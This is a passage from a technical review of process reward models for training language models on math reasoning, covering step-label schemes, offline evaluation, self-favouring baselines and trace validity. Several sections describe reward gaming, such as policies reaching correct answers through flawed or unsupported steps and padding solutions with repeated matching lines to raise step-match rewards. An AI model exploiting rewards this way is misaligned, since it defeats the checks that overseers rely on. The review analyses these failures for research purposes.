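The comparison with other scorers is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues combined TDRM with the answer check but used the ordinary PRM and ORM alone. For the DeepSeek policy, where TDRM has its largest lead, the ordinary PRM (46.4%) and ORM (47.9%) also score higher than the answer check alone. A run combining the answer check with the ordinary PRM would show whether temporal-difference training matters.

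*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* changed the labels themselves. If a share $q$ of the continuations from a step succeed, the step's label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1 - q + q\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

This label approaches Math-Shepherd's soft label as $\eta$ approaches 0, and the hard label as $\eta$ grows. If one of eight continuations reaches the correct answer despite the mistake in the pencil problem, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. This label is 0.29 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.79 at $\eta = 10$.

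The team trained the policies by rejection sampling, generating 16 solutions per problem and fine-tuning on those the PRM scored highest. For two policies on GSM8K and MATH, the new labels beat hard labels by 0.7 to 1.0 points and soft labels by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The comparison includes the starting models but no outcome-trained policy, so it can't show whether any of these labels work better than selecting solutions with correct answers.

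### Do offline tests predict training value?

Researchers usually judge a PRM without training a policy, because this takes much less compute. Gan and colleagues report three such tests for the PRMs they used in training. In best-of-N, the PRM selects among finished solutions; in beam search, it selects which partial solutions to continue; and on ProcessBench, it has to find errors. The best-of-N figures below are averages over six generators, and the beam-search figures are averages over two tests at three search widths.

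| | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | 74.4 | 71.9 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 74.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 63.3 |
| Joint-supervised PRM | 73.6 | 68.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| OVM | 73.9 | 68.8 | 37.6 | 62.9 |
| Pseudo-label PRM | 66.1 | 59.7 | 2.1 | 61.8 |
| CRM | 73.4 | 62.3 | 46.3 | 61.1 |
| Supervised PRM | 69.1 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 59.0 |

Best-of-N and beam search results each have a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after training, compared with 0.64 for ProcessBench. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means no agreement. With seven scorers, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.79 about one time in 20. Best-of-N and beam search therefore seem to be useful guides to accuracy after training, though all the results come from one policy and one research group.

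A scorer's ability to find errors predicted the trained policy's performance less well. OVM's F1 score is little more than half that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, yet the policies trained with them differ by 0.4 points. The pseudo-label PRM almost completely fails on ProcessBench but produced a better policy than the supervised PRM.

A fixed threshold may explain some of this, because an error counts as detected only if the step's score falls below a cut-off such as 0.5. A PRM that gives sound steps 0.99 and bad steps 0.97 would miss every error, but standardising the scores within a group would still separate the steps clearly.

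Offline accuracy alone can't answer this question, because it doesn't measure how training uses the scores. The versions of CRM with and without the logarithm use the same trained model and pick the same solutions in best-of-N, but the policies trained with them were 12 points apart. PURE's PRM ruined a policy when training summed its scores and worked much better when training used the minimum. Gao and colleagues also observed that reward models that help select answers can fail to help in training, or even do harm.

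A PRM's best-of-N results should predict its training results best when training also consists of selecting solutions. In the entropy-regularised experiments, the PRM picked the best of 16 solutions for fine-tuning, so training was best-of-N with one extra step. The new labels gave the best results in both best-of-N and fine-tuning.

### Tuning one's own method

The papers that introduced CRM, TDRM, entropy-regularised labels and RSP each rank their own scorer first. This could be steady progress, but we would also expect it if researchers tune their own method more than the ones they compare it with.

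*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* tests seven values of $\eta$ and selects 2 for one set of training data and 10 for the other. The soft-label and hard-label baselines are the two ends of the same scale, so each has only one setting. If all seven settings were equally good and each measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would look 1.35 points better than it was, on average. The paper shows how best-of-N accuracy on the test problems varies with $\eta$, but doesn't describe a separate validation set for choosing $\eta$.

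Identical settings can also favour one method. Gan and colleagues trained the joint-supervised PRM, the pseudo-label PRM and CRM with the optimisation settings they used for RSP. The pseudo-label PRM learned from its own guesses from the start of training, when they were probably unreliable. This training appears to have failed, since the model's F1 score was 2.1, compared with 56.6 for the PRM trained on the human labels alone. It might have competed much better with RSP if it had started learning from its guesses later. To their credit, Gan and colleagues kept RSP's default data mix for the main comparison, even though a larger share of outcome data gave a higher average.

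A test by another group guards better against this bias. CRM ranked first in its developers' comparison but sixth of seven in Gan and colleagues' comparison. In PURE's own paper, adding step scores to the answer check raised average accuracy by 5.0 points. When CRM's developers compared PURE with their own answer-check run on the same five tests, PURE still led, but by 2.3 points.

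## Do process-rewarded policies write more valid steps?

The comparisons so far have mostly measured final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether step rewards improve the reasoning itself, which could happen even without a gain in accuracy. Trace validity is the soundness of the written steps, judged separately from the answer. It matters most when somebody has to rely on the steps. For example, a teacher who hands out worked solutions can automatically discard those with wrong answers, but that check misses invalid derivations that end in the right answer.

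### Four ways to reach 13

The table below grades four solutions to the pencil problem, all with the correct answer. A is the ordinary solution, and C contains the two errors that cancel. E takes a different route, sharing all 72 pencils among the classes (18 each), then taking 10 back from each class for the office and adding the 5 it already had. F writes 6 × 12 = 72 and then states that each class has 13, without showing how.

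| | Careful human grader | Lines that match A | Rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 4 of 4 | All good |
| C | Wrong from line 2 | 3 of 4 | All good |
| E | Sound | 3 of 5 | All good |
| F | Answer has no support | 2 of 2 | All good |

Matching lines to a reference solution takes few resources and is repeatable, but it penalises E for using an unusual method and gives F a perfect score even though F leaves out the work.

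Math-Shepherd's hard labels are the same for all four solutions, because they record only whether the correct answer can still be reached. Soft labels would give C's second line a lower score, but they would not penalize the jump in F. Neither kind of label rewards sound reasoning when a policy recalls or guesses an answer and writes a few plausible lines before it.

Human graders are the usual standard for checking the other methods, but they often disagree. Language-model judges are cheaper and make errors of their own. If a share $f$ of the solutions are flawed, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the flawed ones and a share $u$ of the sound ones, then

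$$\text{measured share of flawed solutions} = s f + u(1-f)$$

The measured difference between two policies is therefore the true difference multiplied by $s-u$. If a judge flags 60% of flawed solutions and 5% of sound ones, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 5.5 points. A judge that is stricter about one policy's style can also produce a gap where none exists.

Results also depend on whether the judge counts steps or solutions. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. In the 388 solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, but half of the solutions (194) had at least one wrong step.

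### Human step labels on GSM8K

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used human graders to measure validity. Their metric, trace error, is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Two graders checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each model. The policies had 70 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K.

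Their PRM was trained on human step labels, so the experiment doesn't test automatic ones. Their ORM was trained only on final answers. Each policy started either from a prompt with five worked examples or from supervised training on GSM8K's human-written solutions. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, the answer check or the ORM selected among them, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the selected solutions. The PRM instead selected each next step from 96 candidates. At test time, a majority vote or a reward model chose among 96 solutions.

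| Start | Reward in training | Chooser at test time | Trace error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer check | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Human solutions | Answer check | Majority vote | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| Prompt | Answer check | ORM | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Prompt | ORM | ORM | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 4.4 | 14.8 |
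| Human solutions | Answer check | ORM | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's best-known finding comes from the first two rows. The policy trained on final answers and the policy trained on human solutions had similar final-answer error, but the one trained on final answers had higher trace error. The gap is 8.4 points, or 2.3 standard errors, although the graders' disagreement makes it less certain. Trace error for the policy trained on final answers was 7.9% if both graders had to mark a mistake for it to count, and 31.7% if one was enough. This finding compares reinforcement learning with imitation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards.

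The abstract reports a fall in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%, which is easy to misread as the effect of process rewards. The 14.0% belongs to PaLM-540B, a much larger model that earlier researchers had only prompted with examples. The 3.4% belongs to the policy that learned from human solutions and then from the *outcome* reward model, which also chose its answers at test time. (The paper's conclusion credits the 3.4% to supervised training with a PRM as the chooser, but the results table gives 3.5% for that combination.)

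Reinforcement learning contributed little to the fall. Supervised training with a majority vote already gave 11.4%, and using the ORM to select the answers lowered this to 4.4%. Training on the ORM-selected answers then lowered it by another percentage point, or about two solutions in a sample of 200.

The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison of process and outcome rewards, since both policies had the same starting point. The PRM run's trace error was 0.4 percentage points higher than the ORM run's, and its final-answer error was 0.2 points higher. The PRM's human step labels therefore brought no visible benefit over the ORM here.

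Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They found that their ORM did imitate it, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally. Another likely reason is that the ORM scores each step before any later mistakes appear. After 6 × 12 = 72, nothing in the text shows whether the policy will write solution A or solution B, so the ORM's best prediction is that the solution is on track.

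The table's most encouraging result for automatic rewards comes from the policies that started from a prompt. Replacing the answer check with the ORM during training cut their trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Neither policy learned from human reasoning, apart from the five examples in the prompt. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps in other domains are more likely to lead to highly rated outcomes.

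### Higher accuracy with fewer valid traces

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul reported an experiment in which accuracy and validity moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution, with a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Because the labels relied on human-written solutions, they were not automatic in Math-Shepherd's sense. The share is also a single number per solution, so the experiment compares ways of scoring whole solutions.

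The accuracy column in the next table covers all 1,319 test problems. The other columns cover 45 problems chosen to include equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces | Length deviation | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Answer check | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Step matches | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
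| 90% step matches, 10% answer check | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The step-match run was 10 points more accurate than the answer-check run, a gap of more than five standard errors. But it wrote fewer valid traces, and its traces differed more in length from the reference solutions. The last two results contradict the abstract, which reports higher step validity and lower length deviation for process-only training.

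The validity figures correspond to 10 valid traces out of 45 for the step-match run and 18 for the answer-check run. That difference is 1.9 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The mixed reward led to 27 valid traces, 3.9 standard errors more than step matches alone. Giving the answer a 10% weight may have prevented most of the damage, at a loss of 2.6 points of accuracy. But Palandye and colleagues ran each setting once, and even the mixed run produced only two more valid traces than the starting model.

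Another mixture, with 10% of the weight on step matches and 90% on the answer, reached 49.30% accuracy, lower than the answer check alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards gave conflicting signals. The lower score could also be chance variation in a single run, since both mixtures with more weight on step matches did better than the answer check.

Surprisingly, the policy trained only to match reference steps matched fewer of them than any other policy in the table. One reason may be the choice of problems, since a third of the 45 have reference solutions with six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set. Extra steps that match nothing would also lower the share of matching steps.

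The reward may have encouraged repetition as well. In solution B, only the first of four lines matches the reference. If copies count as matches, adding two copies of that line raises the share of matching lines from 1/4 to 3/6 without triggering the length penalty. The paper describes step-match solutions as verbose and sometimes repetitive. The team used GPT-4o to classify errors, and it often found contradictions in these solutions.

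### Filtering solutions instead of scoring them

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROF, which uses step scores only to decide which solutions the policy learns from. The policy writes more solutions than training needs, a PRM scores the steps in each one, and PROF averages those scores. Among the correct solutions, PROF keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection (PROF-POS) or those with the lowest averages (PROF-BOTH). It selects from the two groups separately to keep them balanced, then trains the policy on the remaining solutions with GRPO, using only the answer check as the reward.

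In the pencil problem, PROF would probably keep A and drop C. The policy then never learns from C, although C's reward is not reduced. PROF also ranks solutions lower if they have only one step or too many, which guards against two exploits described earlier.

Ye and colleagues first measured how well this filter works. Of the correct solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated before training, 26.3% contained flawed reasoning, according to Claude. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping a random half would remove 50% on average. About 18% of the solutions that the filter kept were flawed.

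The next table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. "Weighted sum" adds the average step score to the answer check.

| Starting model | Answer check | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

On all three models, PROF-POS beats the answer check by 0.7 to 3.0 points, while the weighted sum does worse than the answer check. Random filtering did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so the scores seem to help. Ye and colleagues also report a gain of almost 2 points at equal estimated computation. PROF offsets the computation used to run the PRM by training on only half of the solutions it generates.

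They then compared the reasoning of the trained 7B policies in two ways. The first took problems that both policies had solved and estimated the chance of success after each step from eight continuations. PROF's steps scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. This estimate, which is the same quantity as Math-Shepherd's soft label, measures how often the continuations succeed and doesn't show whether the step is valid. If each policy completed its own solutions, the more accurate policy would also get higher values for identical steps.

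In the second comparison, Claude checked solutions with correct answers for flaws and found them in 8% of the GRPO policy's and 6% of PROF's. This is a more direct measure, but a gap of that size reaches two standard errors only with about 1,300 solutions per policy. Ye and colleagues call the audit an approximate signal that can't replace careful human judgement.

The drop from 26% before training to 8% after ordinary GRPO is larger than the difference between GRPO and PROF. If the two audits are comparable, training on final answers removed most of the flawed reasoning, and step scores removed a little more.

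### Rewarding only sound derivations

A stricter approach withholds the reward for a correct answer if the derivation is unsound. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with a benchmark of the same name, which is unrelated to the PRIME training method discussed earlier. The benchmark contains 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and 18 experts judged the answer and derivation of each. In a separate sample, human annotators found that 17% of solutions reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

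The team trained two Qwen3 base models with PPO, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the verifier in both runs. The baseline policy earned 1 point for a correct answer, while the other policy earned the point only if the derivation was also sound. The verifier judged each derivation as a whole, so the second policy's reward was not a step reward.

| | Answer only | Answer and derivation | Difference |
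|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of seven tests | 37.12 | 41.70 | +4.58 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, average of seven tests | 43.15 | 47.07 | +3.92 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, MATH-500 | 85.00 | 91.20 | +6.20 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, SuperGPQA | 41.26 | 31.60 | −9.66 |

These scores measure accuracy, so they show that judging the derivation helped the policies reach correct answers, but not that the policies reasoned more soundly. The gain on MATH-500 is about three standard errors. The 14B model lost almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, but gained an average of 6.2 points on the other six tests.

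A better answer check made a difference of similar size. The 14B model averaged 39.07% when a rule compared answers, and 4.1 points more when GPT-OSS-120B judged only the answer. A rule can easily reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Some of the further gain from judging derivations may also come from better answer checking, if having to follow the derivation makes the verifier judge the answer more carefully.

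GPT-OSS-120B often misjudges derivations. On the benchmark's solutions with correct answers but flawed derivations, it was right only 45.9% of the time, and four specialised verifiers scored between 5% and 12%. These solutions are harder than average for GPT-OSS-120B because the team used it to select cases where its repeated verdicts disagreed. It probably caught a larger share of flawed derivations in training, but many may still have earned the full reward.

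Two experiments with rubrics (lists of grading criteria) did measure the resulting reasoning. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each problem from its own correct and flawed solutions. During training, a language model assigned each criterion to a step, and the method added the step scores to the advantage from the final answer. On AIME 2025, 46.7% of the policy's attempts had a correct answer and no wrong step, compared with 34.5% for a policy that received one rubric score for the whole solution. Every attempt with a correct answer had only correct steps, so 46.7% is also the policy's accuracy. The measure therefore doesn't separate better reasoning from more correct answers. The baseline also used a rubric, so the comparison doesn't show the gain over the answer check alone.

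This method standardises each step against the step with the same number in the group's other solutions, so it can compare steps that do different things. For example, the second line of A subtracts the office's pencils, while the second line of E divides all the pencils among the classes. Even so, removing this standardisation made training collapse.

The other experiment shows that one kind of flaw can replace another. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses "miracle steps" to mean sudden jumps to an answer without valid reasoning, as in solution F. Rubric training cut these from 175 to 50, while "outcome irrelevance" rose from 67 to 118. The paper attributes the rise to longer, more detailed solutions. A judge that counts any flaw would show a smaller improvement, although an unexplained answer is usually more serious than an irrelevant line.

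### What training on answers does to reasoning

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, an answer check rewards soundness indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this idea into a theorem about GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions with sound reasoning, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of a correct answer after sound and flawed reasoning. With large groups whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

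$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, GRPO on average reinforces sound reasoning and discourages flawed reasoning. For example, if half of the solutions are sound, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.2, the average advantage is +0.70 for sound solutions and −0.70 for flawed ones.

The result holds only on average, so training can still reinforce some kinds of flawed reasoning. In the same example, a flawed solution that happens to reach the correct answer has an advantage of +0.90. A shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time, such as recalling a familiar answer, has an average advantage of +0.50 because its success rate is above the group's 55%. Training would make this shortcut more common even while discouraging flawed reasoning overall. Ye and colleagues start from almost the same calculation and emphasise this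 risk, whereas Wen and colleagues emphasise the average.

To test their claim, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning. (Palandye and colleagues use the name CoT-Pass@1 for plain accuracy.) If a model gets the right answer in 10% of attempts, but both the answer and the reasoning are right in only 1%, its chance of success in 64 attempts is 99.9% on the usual measure and 47% on this one.

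The comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning on final answers. On ordinary Pass@K, a base model often catches up with its trained version when both get many attempts. On CoT-Pass@K, with an 8-billion-parameter language model judging the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. The improvement also appeared early in a separate training run.

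If the judge occasionally accepts bad reasoning, the base model has many chances to pass by luck over 1,024 attempts, which would make the trained model's lead look smaller than it is. The judge could also exaggerate the lead by rejecting sound but oddly written solutions. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by hand. Their experiment had no policy trained on step rewards, so it shows that answer rewards can improve reasoning but doesn't test whether step rewards would improve it more.

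Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested a related ability, finding errors in other models' solutions. On ProcessBench, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had average F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7, while the best dedicated PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. Feng and colleagues describe the two reasoning models as products of pure reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, also had supervised training on written reasoning. The reasoning models work through a solution at length before giving a verdict, so they use more computation than a PRM that returns a number.

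The team's own training run is cleaner evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO and final-answer rewards, and it got better at judging reasoning steps as its accuracy rose. On GSM8K and MATH, its F1 score for judging steps rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, faster than accuracy did. Some of this early rise could come from learning to reason before answering rather than from getting better at recognizing valid steps.

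A model that can judge steps may still write unsound ones, or even miss its own mistakes. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge 64 of its own solutions to a difficult competition problem. It approved 55, but only two were correct.
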